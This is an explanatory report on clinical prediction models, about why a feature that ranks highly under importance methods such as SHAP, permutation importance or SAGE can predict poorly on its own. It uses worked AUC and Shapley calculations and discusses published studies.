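# Why a feature that ranks highly in a clinical prediction model can predict poorly on its own

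## What it means for a feature to predict alone and to matter in a model

A laboratory value can rank first in a clinical prediction model's importance chart yet predict barely better than guessing when used alone. Both findings can be true because the chart shows how much the value contributes to one particular model that also uses many other measurements, not how well it predicts without them.

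A clinical prediction model uses a patient's measurements to estimate the risk of having a disease now or of a later event such as a stroke. Each input, such as a laboratory value, age or symptom, is called a feature. A classifier is a model that assigns patients to outcome groups or gives each one a risk. Many classifiers are regression equations with a visible weight for each feature. Others, such as neural networks and random forests (which average many decision trees), have no short formula to inspect, so developers often run an explanation method afterwards. The method uses one of several formulas to give each feature an importance score, and the features are then charted in order of score.

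Developers can draw such a chart without measuring accuracy. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) fitted a random forest and a logistic regression to 1,189 heart-disease records with 11 features. Both models ranked the type of chest pain and the slope of the ST segment, a stretch of the electrocardiogram, highly. Because the primer was meant to demonstrate explanation methods, the researchers set no patients aside for testing, and they warn that agreement between the two rankings is not evidence of predictive performance. That evidence has to come from patients whose records were not used to fit the models.

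### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

A test that uses one laboratory value needs a cut-off, above which a patient counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the test marks positive. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it marks negative.

In a constructed example of ten patients, four have the outcome, with values of 3.1, 4.0, 5.2 and 6.8, and six do not, with values of 2.5, 3.6, 4.0, 4.7, 5.9 and 6.1. A cut-off of 5.0 correctly identifies two of the four patients with the outcome (sensitivity 50%) and correctly rules out four of the six without it (specificity 67%). Lowering the cut-off to 3.0 raises sensitivity to 100%, but specificity drops to 17% because only one patient without the outcome tests negative. Sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off, so a single figure for the whole test has to take every cut-off into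 account.

The usual figure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against one minus specificity for every possible cut-off. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the area as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher value than a randomly chosen patient without it. To calculate it, one compares every patient who has the outcome with every patient who does not. A pair scores 1 point if the patient with the outcome has the higher value, half a point for a tie and 0 otherwise. The ten patients make 4 × 6 = 24 pairs.

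| Value in the patient with the outcome | Patients without the outcome who have a lower value | Ties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4.0 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 5.2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6.8 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The points add up to 13.5, and 13.5 / 24 gives an AUC of 0.56. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Hanley and McNeil calculated an AUC of 0.893 from one reader's ratings of computed tomography images from 109 patients with neurological problems, where 51 of the images were abnormal. A full model can reach similar values. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.91 for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, in 894 women whose data were not used to build it.

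The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although every high-risk woman would then appear safe. The AUC also does not account for the harm each kind of error does, so they reject the idea of a value above which a model becomes "useful". An AUC near 0.5 is easier to interpret, because a feature that hardly orders patients better than chance will not be a good general test at any cut-off, although it may still pick out a small group of patients at one end of its range.

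### How to measure a feature on its own

Standalone accuracy is how well a feature predicts the outcome when it is the only input, measured in patients not used for fitting. The simplest method uses the feature's raw value as the score. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, describe this as a single-variable classifier, with the sign reversed for features that are lower in sick patients. Reversing the sign turns an AUC of 0.30 into 0.70. The analyst has to choose the direction using the training patients. If they instead pick whichever direction looks better on the test patients, the AUC can never fall below 0.5, and pure noise will seem slightly predictive.

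A raw value can also predict poorly on its own when both high and low values are dangerous. Suppose, in another constructed example, that four patients with a heart-rhythm disturbance have potassium levels of 2.8, 3.0, 5.8 and 6.1 millimoles per litre, while six patients without one all have levels between 3.9 and 4.6. If we pair each patient who has the disturbance with each who doesn't, the patient with the disturbance has the higher level in 12 of the 24 pairs, so the AUC is 0.5. An analyst who checked only the raw value would conclude that potassium is useless, even though its distance from 4.2 separates the two groups perfectly.

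A one-feature model can capture a curved relation if it is flexible enough, such as a smooth curve or a small decision tree that turns each value into a predicted risk. Guyon and Elisseeff recommend non-linear fits because correlation detects only straight-line relations, but they add that such fits can overfit, meaning that they match chance patterns in the training sample. Transforming the feature first, for instance by squaring it or taking its logarithm, is a more cautious alternative. With a yes-or-no outcome, a model of the right shape can in principle detect any relation between the feature and the outcome, because if the true risk varies at all with the feature, ranking patients by that risk gives an AUC above 0.5.

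A flexible model has to be tested on patients it was not fitted to, but few clinical studies have enough patients to set some aside only for testing. Cross-validation lets the analyst use every patient for both fitting and testing. The analyst divides the patients into, say, five parts, fits the one-feature model on four and predicts the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Each patient's prediction therefore comes from a model fitted without that patient. Any tuning, including the choice of how far the curve may bend, must use only the four training parts. Van Calster and colleagues class cross-validation as internal validation because all the patients come from the same population. External validation uses patients from another place, period or setting. A feature's AUC can change between the two, so a feature that predicts poorly in one hospital may not do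 so in every other.

The same design can use error instead of the AUC. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) compare the error of a model that has one variable with the error of a model that predicts the same number for everybody, calculating both on data not used for training. The difference between the two errors is what the variable contributes on its own.

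### How far chance moves an AUC

Ten patients are far too few to establish that a feature is weak, and the same often holds for a hundred. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error (SE) of an AUC, which measures how much the figure would vary between samples of the same size. Write n₁ for the number of patients with the outcome, n₀ for the number without it and A for the true AUC:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

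Here Q₁ is the probability that two random patients with the outcome both score higher than one random patient without it. Q₂ is the probability that one random patient with the outcome scores higher than two random patients without it. The formula includes these two extra terms because each patient appears in many pairs, so one patient with an unusual value affects many comparisons at once.

For a feature that carries no information the formula becomes short. All scores then come from the same distribution, so A = 1/2. Among any three patients, each is equally likely to have the lowest score, which makes Q₁ = 1/3, and equally likely to have the highest, which makes Q₂ = 1/3. Both differences from A² equal 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the expression reduces to

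SE = √[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12n₁n₀)]

This version assumes no ties. With 47 cases and 30 controls, it gives a standard error of √(78 / 16,920) = 0.068. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.13, to each side of 0.5, so a worthless feature will usually have an AUC between 0.37 and 0.63 in a study of that size. If the researchers try 100 such features, they should expect about five to fall outside this range.

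The same study could also underestimate a feature's AUC. An observed value of 0.52 is compatible with a true value of 0.65, which is modest but well above chance. Narrowing the margin to ±0.05 takes roughly 256 patients in each group. The formula also assumes a fixed scoring rule. Refitting a flexible one-feature model in every round of cross-validation adds some variation, so the real margin is likely to be somewhat wider.

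### Five meanings of "this feature matters"

A clinician who sees an importance chart might have several questions about a feature, and only one of them is how accurately it predicts on its own. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, sort these questions by what would make a feature irrelevant. They identify five main notions of relevance, each with a precise condition under which a feature's relevance is zero.

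| Notion | The feature is irrelevant if | A clinical question of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal association | the outcome is statistically independent of the feature | If I knew only this laboratory value, would it change my estimate of the patient's risk? |
| Conditional association | the outcome is independent of the feature for patients who are alike on all other features | I already have the rest of the record. Would this value still change my estimate? |
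| Effect on achievable error | the best model without the feature is as accurate as the best model with it | If the hospital stopped running this test and we rebuilt the model, would predictions get worse? |
| Effect on the model's function | the model's output never changes when only this input changes | If I typed in a different value and left everything else alone, would the displayed risk move? |
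| Causal effect | setting the feature to another value would leave the outcome's distribution as it was | If a drug lowered this value, would fewer patients fall ill? |

Marginal and conditional association are properties of a patient population, regardless of the model. Achievable error also depends on the family of models and how mistakes are scored. A feature's effect on the model's function is a property of the software alone, so one could measure it using invented records. Causal effect is what would happen under an intervention, and hospital records alone are seldom enough to establish it.

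Raskutti and colleagues prove that conditional association and achievable error are equivalent tests of whether a feature matters if the family of models is rich enough to contain the true risks and the scoring rule gives its best expected score only to those risks. The tests can disagree when the family is too limited. For example, body mass index is a function of weight and height, so it adds no information once both are known. But a simple additive regression on weight and height cannot reproduce the index, and may well predict better with it included.

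In an example from the same paper, a model averages two identical copies of one measurement. Both copies matter to the function because its output responds to each, but either is redundant given the other. A feature can also cause the outcome and add nothing to a prediction. If salt intake affected stroke only by raising blood pressure, a model that already had the relevant blood pressure would gain nothing from salt intake, although eating less salt would still prevent strokes.

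Marginal association and causal effect agree when researchers assign the feature's value at random, as in a trial. In ordinary care, they can differ. Padmanabhan and colleagues recount the case of a risk model that predicted lower risk for patients with asthma because those patients had typically received more aggressive treatment. The association was real, but a doctor would have been wrong to conclude from it that asthma was protective.

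Such disagreements also occur in molecular data. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest to tell 362 ductal from 99 lobular tumours using 300 molecular features, reached an AUC of 0.770 in cross-validation, and then applied twelve importance methods. Integrated gradients, which adds up the changes in a model's output as the inputs move from a reference point to their actual values, gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin, and the predicted probability changed rapidly with the level of that protein. Knockoffs, a procedure that compares each feature with a synthetic stand-in to detect conditional association, found no association for beta-catenin once the other features were taken into account. One microRNA showed the opposite pattern, with a high knockoff score and a nearly flat average prediction curve. Nobody knows which molecules truly matter in these tumours, so the comparison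 cannot show which method was more accurate. It does show that a researcher could have identified a different top molecule from the same data by asking a different question about importance.

### Marginal and conditional association do not imply each other

A feature can rank highly in a model but predict poorly on its own because of the difference between the first two rows of the table. A standalone test measures marginal association, while a model with dozens of other measurements can also use conditional association. A feature may have either type of association without the other.

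Duplicate features have marginal but not conditional association with the outcome. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, two yes-or-no features are always equal and the outcome equals both. Each feature predicts perfectly alone, with an AUC of 1, but adds nothing once the other is known. Near-duplicates behave similarly. In one of their simulations, the same researchers gave each useful feature a closely correlated proxy that played no part in producing the outcome. Plain correlation with the outcome assigned importance to the proxies, whereas knockoffs pushed their scores to zero, more reliably as the samples grew from 50 to 5,000. Conditional association is harder to measure than marginal association, and small clinical studies can easily get it wrong.

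A feature can also matter in a model without predicting alone, and one example is enough to show this. Two unrelated yes-or-no features are each present in half of all patients, and the outcome occurs when exactly one of them is present. Knowing either feature alone leaves the risk at one half, but knowing both is enough to predict the outcome exactly. Guyon and Elisseeff reached the same conclusion with constructed data, in which adding a variable that was useless by itself to another variable clearly improved the separation of two groups.

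Raskutti and colleagues prove that if a feature is statistically independent of all the others and has no conditional association with the outcome, it has no marginal association either. A feature that predicts well alone but adds nothing to a model must therefore overlap with the other features. However, a feature can be useless alone and still improve a model even when it has no statistical relation to any other feature, so a table of correlations among the inputs will not reveal every feature of this kind.

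Many researchers screen candidate markers one at a time and drop those with an AUC near 0.5 before they build any model. Bansal and Pepe (2013), in *When does combining markers improve classification performance*, identified settings in which a new marker that performs very poorly alone greatly improves performance when combined with an existing one. Screening would discard these markers. They also examined selecting candidates by their joint performance with existing markers and found that this can help, but only in studies with large numbers of subjects. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen suggest choosing the importance measure to fit the decision. Marginal importance suits a cheap measurement that has to work by itself, for instance when a clinic cannot collect all the features. Conditional importance suits the decision whether to pay for one more measurement when others are already available.

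## How importance scores are calculated and what can distort them

Importance scores can be calculated with several formulas, and the same feature in the same model may rank high under one and low under another. Some formulas compare the model's predictions with patients' actual outcomes. Others measure only how much the feature changes the predictions, so they produce a ranking even when the predictions are wrong.

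An importance score can describe one fitted model, the learning algorithm behind it, or the true relation between the features and the outcome. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *xplainfi* because the same algorithm would produce a somewhat different model from another sample of patients. A chart of scores from one fitted model describes the disease only as far as that model is accurate.

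### Coefficients and tree splits

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the log-odds of the outcome, where p is the predicted risk:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

A raw weight depends on the unit of measurement, so analysts multiply it by the feature's standard deviation. In a constructed example, age has a weight of 0.05 per year and a standard deviation of 12 years, which gives a standardized coefficient of 0.60. Creatinine has a weight of 0.004 per micromole per litre and a standard deviation of 75, which gives 0.30. The standardized coefficient, used as the importance score, is the change in log-odds when the feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. Fitting the model uses patients' outcomes to set the weights, but calculating the score doesn't involve comparing predictions with those outcomes. A regression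 that overfits can therefore have large standardized coefficients.

Correlated features make the weights hard to interpret. La Cava, Bauer and colleagues (2019) warn in *Interpretation of machine learning predictions for patient outcomes in electronic health records* that the weights may compensate for one another, so no single weight shows the effect of its own feature. Haemoglobin and haematocrit, two closely related measures of red blood cells, could receive large weights of opposite sign that mostly cancel out. A feature that is unrelated to the outcome can also get a large weight because it corrects another feature.

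Decision trees have no such weights. A tree divides patients with a series of questions, such as whether creatinine is above 120, and the software picks each question to make the resulting groups as uniform in outcome as possible. Gini impurity measures how mixed a group is. If a share p of the group has the outcome, the impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when all or none of the patients have the outcome and 0.5 when half do.

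Suppose that 40 of 100 patients have the outcome, so the impurity is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A cut-off for creatinine divides them into 50 patients with 30 cases and 50 patients with 10 cases. The two groups have impurities of 0.48 and 0.32, which average 0.40, so this split reduces impurity by 0.08. To get the impurity importance of creatinine, the software adds up the reductions from every split that uses it, giving more weight to splits of larger groups, and averages over all the trees. It then usually rescales the scores so that they sum to 1. The calculation uses outcome labels only from the training patients, so a split that matches a chance pattern can count as much as one that would hold up in new patients.

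Impurity importance also favours features with many different values. La Cava and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of possible cut-offs, each of which could reduce impurity by chance. For example, if two of four patients have the outcome, the impurity is 0.5. An uninformative yes-or-no feature that is present in two patients separates the cases perfectly in 2 of the 6 equally likely arrangements and does not reduce impurity in the other 4, so the average reduction is 0.17. An uninformative laboratory value that is different in every patient also separates the cases perfectly in 2 of 6 orderings, but in the other 4 the best cut-off still isolates one patient and reduces impurity by 0.17, so the average reduction is 0.28. The laboratory value therefore scores two-thirds higher on average, although neither feature is informative. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026)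 describes the same bias and proposes lowering a feature's score when its apparent importance is unstable.

### Shuffling or removing a feature

Permutation importance measures how much a finished model depends on a feature for its accuracy. The analyst first records the model's performance on test patients, then shuffles one feature's values among those patients and runs the model again. If the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.74, the feature's permutation importance is 0.06. With a loss function L, which measures prediction error, the formula is

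Permutation importance of feature j = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Here Y is the outcome, f is the fitted model, X is the full set of features, X̃ⱼ is the shuffled feature, X₋ⱼ is the other features, and E is the average over patients. Both terms contain the outcome, so a feature that does not help the model predict correctly scores near zero. Burk and colleagues recommend averaging over several shuffles because each shuffle is random.

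Shuffling a feature breaks its link to the outcome and to every other feature. If an analyst shuffles haemoglobin and leaves haematocrit alone, some test patients will have the haemoglobin of a severely anaemic person and the haematocrit of a healthy one. The training data contained no such patients, so the model's predictions for them may be arbitrary. Part of the fall in accuracy then comes from these impossible combinations, not from the loss of information about haemoglobin.

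Conditional permutation importance avoids most implausible combinations of feature values. The analyst draws each replacement value from those that are plausible given the patient's other features, rather than from any patient. The score then reflects conditional association, but the method requires a separate model of how the features depend on one another, and errors in that model affect the score. The simplest choice, a multivariate normal distribution, is fast but works only for continuous features.

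Drop-and-refit importance removes the feature before training:

Drop-and-refit importance of feature j = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

The model f₋ⱼ is trained with the same learning algorithm but without feature j. It can give more weight to related features to compensate, which a fixed model cannot do. Both the training and the comparison of errors use outcome labels. The score estimates how much the feature affects the achievable error, and calculating it requires training one more model for every feature in the chart.

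Burk and colleagues also include the one-feature comparison that Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use, but they consider it rarely useful because simpler statistics can measure the association between one feature and the outcome. That association is still relevant here, because this report compares a feature's rank with how well the feature predicts on its own.

### SHAP values

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, divides one patient's prediction among the features. It uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a payout among the players of a cooperative game. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, describe the calculation as revealing the patient's features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the model's expected output, and averaging the changes over every possible order. For feature j, the formula is

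φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum is over every set S of features that excludes j. Here p is the total number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output for this patient when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all p! orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j.

A constructed model with two yes-or-no features shows how this works:

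risk = 0.1 + 0.3A + 0.1B

Each feature is present in half of all patients, independently of the other, so the average predicted risk is 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.30. A patient who has A but not B has a predicted risk of 0.40. If we first reveal that A is present, the expected risk rises from 0.30 to 0.45, a change of +0.15. Revealing that B is absent then lowers it to 0.40, a change of −0.05. If we reveal B first, the expected risk falls from 0.30 to 0.25, and revealing A then raises it to 0.40. The changes are the same in both orders, so the SHAP values are +0.15 for A and −0.05 for B. Adding them to the average of 0.30 gives the patient's predicted risk of 0.40.

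In patients without A, its SHAP value is −0.15, and in patients with B, the SHAP value of B is +0.05. Each feature's SHAP value is the same size in every patient, so mean absolute SHAP, the average size across patients, is 0.15 for A and 0.05 for B. On a chart, A's bar would be three times as long as B's. Both orders of adding the features give the same changes here because the model adds up its features. When features interact, the changes depend on the order, and SHAP interaction values can measure the joint part separately.

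*CLE-SH* (Kim, Lee and Seo, 2024) examined 33 biomedical machine-learning papers from one week in April 2024 and found that 84.8% included a SHAP summary plot, which lists the features in order of importance. Only one paper applied a statistical method to the SHAP values, but it did not use that method to validate the ranking.

### What the model is told about unrevealed features

A model needs a value for every input, so the software has to fill in the features not yet revealed. Marginal SHAP draws their values from all patients. Conditional SHAP draws them only from patients who resemble the patient being explained on the revealed features. The two versions give the same scores when features are independent, as A and B were, but can differ greatly when features are correlated.

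Suppose a model calculates risk as 0.2 + 0.4A, and patients' charts also record a feature C that the model does not use. Half of all patients have A, half have C, and 80% have either both or neither. For a patient with both, the predicted risk is 0.60, which is 0.20 above the average of 0.40. Under marginal SHAP, knowing C does not change the values drawn for A, so C receives 0 and A receives the full 0.20. Under conditional SHAP, revealing C first raises the expected risk from 0.40 to 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52, because 80% of patients with C also have A. Revealing C after A changes nothing. C's SHAP value is the average of 0.12 and 0, or 0.06, and A receives the remaining 0.14.

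Marginal SHAP better shows which inputs the model uses, although, like ordinary shuffling, it evaluates the model on some impossible combinations of patient data. Conditional SHAP uses realistic combinations but can assign importance to a feature that has no effect on the model's output. A chart labelled only "SHAP" may show either version. By default, the software that Lundberg and colleagues introduced for tree-based models estimates conditional expectations from the paths through the trees, but it also has an option that treats the features as independent.

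### Shapley values for accuracy

SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importance) applies the same averaging rule to the model's accuracy instead of its predictions. Here, v(S) is the reduction in prediction error when the model uses the features in S, compared with giving every patient the same prediction. The scores of all features add up to the model's total reduction in error. SAGE needs outcome labels because error depends on what happened to the patients.

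The table shows how much this matters for the model with risk = 0.1 + 0.3A + 0.1B. It gives the scores of A, with squared error as the loss, when the same model is applied to two populations. In the first, the formula gives the true risks. In the second, 30% of patients have the outcome regardless of A and B.

| Score of feature A | Formula gives the true risks | Outcome unrelated to A and B |
|---|---|---|
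| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Permutation importance | 0.045 | 0 |
| SAGE | 0.0225 | −0.0225 |
| Standalone AUC | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Mean absolute SHAP is identical in the two populations because its formula doesn't include outcomes. Permutation importance falls to zero because shuffling a worthless feature doesn't make predictions worse. SAGE becomes negative because predictions that use A are worse than a constant prediction of 0.30. Burk and colleagues likewise note that averages of absolute SHAP values describe the scale of the model's output, not changes in loss. Lundberg and colleagues' software can also explain a model's loss, using outcome labels, but the usual summary chart explains the output.

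SAGE also has marginal and conditional versions. The conditional version requires the distribution of the remaining features given each possible subset of features, and p features have 2ᵖ subsets. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, note that exact conditional sampling is intractable, so the standard method approximates it by drawing from the marginal distribution.

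### Rankings from inaccurate models

Mean absolute SHAP produces a top-ranked feature for any model whose predictions vary between patients, even if those predictions are poor. *Needle-Free Bedside and Anthropometric Measures Show Weak Discrimination* (Garcia-Carrillo, Guzmán-Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. The study tested whether 15 measures that need no blood sample, including age, grip strength, walking speed, blood pressure and waist size, could identify Mexican adults with at least two of four blood abnormalities: high C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), low HDL cholesterol, high total cholesterol and vitamin D deficiency. Of the 2,000 participants, 43% had at least two.

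Sixteen algorithms had cross-validated AUCs between 0.481 and 0.524. When the researchers predicted each of the four blood abnormalities separately, the AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.56. All these models used the full set of needle-free measures rather than single features. The researchers also repeated the whole analysis 300 times, shuffling the outcomes each time. In about 38% of the repetitions, the AUC was at least as high as with the real outcomes.

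Logistic regression appeared to do better on a single held-out fifth of the participants, with an AUC of 0.584 (95% confidence interval 0.528 to 0.638). But across 200 random divisions of the same data, the median AUC was 0.518, and only two divisions reached 0.584. A team that had tried only one division could have reported a weak but statistically significant model.

The SHAP chart still ranked every measure in a boosted-tree model called LightGBM. All the body measurements and vital signs ranked above grip strength and walking speed, and sex and the use of a walking aid ranked last. Garcia-Carrillo and colleagues wrote that the attributions "largely reflect in-sample noise". The low ranks of sex and walking-aid use fit that explanation, because trees that fit noise have fewer ways to split a yes-or-no feature. Grip strength's low rank is no better supported than any other measure's high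 rank.

Overfitting can have a similar effect when the model has learned something real. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and clinical correlates of diabetes in hospitalized heart failure patients*, studied 2,008 hospital patients with heart failure, 466 of whom had diabetes. They trained two tree-based models, XGBoost and a random forest, to identify the patients with diabetes, and used SHAP to rank the features. The AUC fell from 0.840 in training to 0.622 in testing for XGBoost, and from 0.872 to 0.656 for the random forest. White blood cell count ranked first in both models, followed by potassium and HDL cholesterol.

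The association between white cell count and diabetes was real in these data, but it was weak. Patients with diabetes had a mean count of 8.13 (standard deviation 3.82) and those without had a mean of 7.06 (standard deviation 3.33). If both groups followed normal distributions, the standalone AUC would be

AUC = Φ[(8.13 − 7.06) / √(3.82² + 3.33²)] = Φ(0.21) = 0.58

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same calculation gives about 0.55 for potassium and 0.56 for HDL cholesterol. White cell counts are usually skewed, so these are rough estimates, but they suggest that the top three features would each predict poorly alone. The agreement between the two models adds little, since both learned from the same patients. Li and colleagues presented the machine-learning analysis as a complement to their regression, mainly for ranking variables, and did not propose white cell count as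 a test for diabetes.

A model that predicts poorly can still rank features correctly. In *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024) created data with 10,000 records and 20 independent features whose true weights increased in equal steps, then reduced the AUC of a random forest in two ways. When they removed records, the ranking moved away from the original order, rapidly once the AUC fell below about 0.8. When they removed the strongest features instead, the remaining ones stayed in nearly the same order even at AUCs of 0.6 to 0.7. In six real medical datasets, removing features preserved the ranking better than removing records in three and worse in the other three. Only two of these differences were statistically significant, one in each direction.

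Newer theory supports the general idea. Paillard and colleagues prove that the error in a drop-and-refit score depends mainly on excess risk, which is how much worse a model performs than the best possible model with the same features:

estimated importance − true importance = (excess risk without feature j) − (excess risk with all features) + sampling error

The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of patients. A model trained on too few patients has a high excess risk, but a well-trained model of an inherently hard-to-predict outcome may have a low excess risk despite its low AUC. Its importance scores can then be correct, but a correctly scored feature may still predict barely better than chance. Under further assumptions, a separate theorem shows that excess risk also dominates the error in SAGE scores. Neither theorem covers mean absolute SHAP.

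### Categories that appear only once

Small datasets with detailed categories can distort SHAP even when the model predicts fairly well. In *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, González (2026) trained twelve kinds of model to predict which mutated protein fragments from tumours would provoke an immune response, which matters for personalized cancer vaccines. The dataset had 199 fragments from 173 genes. HLA molecules display these fragments on the cell surface, and the dataset also recorded which of 31 HLA variants displayed each one.

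In the five kinds of model that give every gene its own weight, the gene received 68.7% to 81.7% of the total mean absolute SHAP, and the HLA variant received 8.4% to 14.3%. The six tree-based models reversed the order, with 36.9% to 59.7% for the HLA variant and at most 3.7% for the gene. González then removed the gene and retrained all twelve models. Their average balanced accuracy, which is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, hardly changed, from 0.719 to 0.714. Removing the HLA variant as well reduced it to 0.629.

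González shuffled the categories among the fragments and refitted the models to find out where the gene's SHAP share came from. In four of the five models with a weight for every gene, the shuffled gene column had almost exactly the same share as the real one, with ratios of real to shuffled between 0.98 and 1.04. Most genes appeared only once, so their weights each depended on a single fragment and could become large by chance. Changing the gene then changed the prediction a lot, which is what SHAP measures. The HLA variant passed the same check in all six tree-based models, where its real share was 2.31 to 4.30 times its shuffled share.

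The evidence against the gene is strong on average but less clear for individual models. Linear discriminant analysis, which had the highest balanced accuracy, fell from 0.760 to 0.713 without the gene. That drop is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.100 between its test folds, so with 199 fragments it could easily be chance. The tree-based models probably avoided the problem because the software converted the gene into 173 yes-or-no columns, most of which could isolate only one fragment. A single numeric column with 173 values would have given them many more possible cut-offs.

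### Duplicated tests and strong features with low ranks

Medical records often contain several measurements of nearly the same thing, and most importance scores divide the credit among them. Suppose that an outcome equals a test result plus random noise, and a model uses the test result as its prediction. The hospital then adds an exact copy of the result to its data, and a new model averages the two. The new model makes the same predictions, but most importance scores now give each copy only part of the credit that the original test received.

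| Score | Are outcome labels used to calculate it? | Test alone in the model | Each of two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized coefficient | Only when fitting the model | 1 | 0.5 |
| Permutation importance | Yes | 2 | 0.5 |
| Conditional permutation importance | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Drop-and-refit importance | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | Only when fitting the model | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| SAGE | Yes | 1 | 0.5 |

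When a model relies equally on two identical copies of a feature, shuffling one copy changes the prediction half as much as shuffling the original feature did. Permutation importance therefore falls to a quarter, because squared error grows with the square of the change in the prediction. Drop-and-refit importance falls to zero because the refitted model can use the remaining copy instead. In a random forest, impurity importance would also be split between the copies, since different trees would use different ones.

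Credit splitting can give a low rank to a feature that predicts well on its own, the reverse of a high-ranking feature that predicts poorly alone. Each copy of the test predicts as well alone as the original did, but its bar on the importance chart is shorter or missing. If five copies split the credit equally, each would have a fifth of the original's mean absolute SHAP value, and an unrelated, weaker test could rank above all of them. A clinician who took the top-ranked test to be the best single test would then choose the wrong one.

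A feature that only partly overlaps with another can also score zero despite having predictive value on its own. In the earlier model with risk = 0.2 + 0.4A, feature C agrees with A in 80% of patients but is not part of the formula. If the formula gives the true risks, C has a standalone AUC of 0.625, compared with 0.71 for A, but its marginal SHAP, permutation importance and drop-and-refit importance are all zero. A clinic that could not measure A could reasonably use C instead, though C would predict less well. González's linear models show that noise can also lower a useful feature's importance score. In linear discriminant analysis, the HLA variant received 8.4% of the SHAP total, although the same method reached a balanced accuracy of 0.681 with that variant alone.

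Researchers disagree about whether a stand-in such as C should receive any credit. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose that, at a minimum, a feature should have zero importance exactly when it has no association with the outcome conditional on the other features. Conditional SAGE fails this requirement. In the paper's simulation of two features with a correlation of 0.6, only the first affected the outcome, but SAGE also gave the second a positive score. In theory, the second feature's share of the credit is half of 0.6², or 18%. A feature is certain to score zero under conditional SAGE only if it is independent of the outcome and of all the other features, so Reyero Lobo and colleagues warn that using Shapley values to select features may lead to false discoveries.

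Yasenov and Adams-Cohen argue that giving some credit to a proxy is not an error, because Shapley importance is meant to share credit among measurements that carry the same information. They differ mostly about what the scores are for with Reyero Lobo and colleagues, who accept that a discount for redundancy may be unwanted when the goal is purely prediction. However, shared credit is a poor guide for choosing a small set of tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the Shapley rules do not lead to a suitable selection of features.

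None of these scores is designed to measure how well a feature predicts on its own. Even without estimation error, a score of zero from drop-and-refit or conditional permutation shows only that the feature has no association with the outcome after accounting for the other features. The feature could still be associated with the outcome when considered alone.

### Different rankings from equally good models

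When two features carry nearly the same information, a learning algorithm may rely on either one without losing accuracy. A small change in the training patients, or in the random numbers used during training, can then move a feature from the top of the importance chart to the bottom. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning* (2026), a materials science study, reports that similar accuracy does not guarantee similar SHAP rankings across different types of model.

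Rankings also vary with the choice of score. La Cava and colleagues used health records from a system with 899,128 patients to predict seven diagnoses, including diabetes, kidney disease and Alzheimer's disease, from 147 features. They compared one-feature regressions, standardized coefficients, impurity importance and permutation importance, and found that the scores generally correlated poorly, even when the models performed similarly well. Permutation importance scores from random forests and XGBoost agreed most closely and matched clinical knowledge most often. That match is weak evidence that the scores are correct, because a score that favours familiar risk factors would also match.

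Averaging over many models can reduce the instability. Paillard and colleagues compared averaging the importance scores of separate models with averaging the models' predictions and then scoring the combined model. In simulations, scoring the combined model gave more accurate results for drop-and-refit importance and SAGE, because averaging predictions reduces excess risk and averaging scores does not. The choice made little difference for permutation importance.

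They also applied both approaches to 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank health study to find blood proteins that predict body mass index. Ten models combined explained 62% of the variance, while the individual models explained 54% on average. The combined model also gave clearer importance scores to several proteins with known links to insulin and body fat. The averaged scores for these proteins had error bars that largely overlapped zero. However, the researchers had first narrowed 2,922 proteins to the 50 with the strongest individual linear associations, so their ranking could not include a protein that was weak alone but useful in combination.

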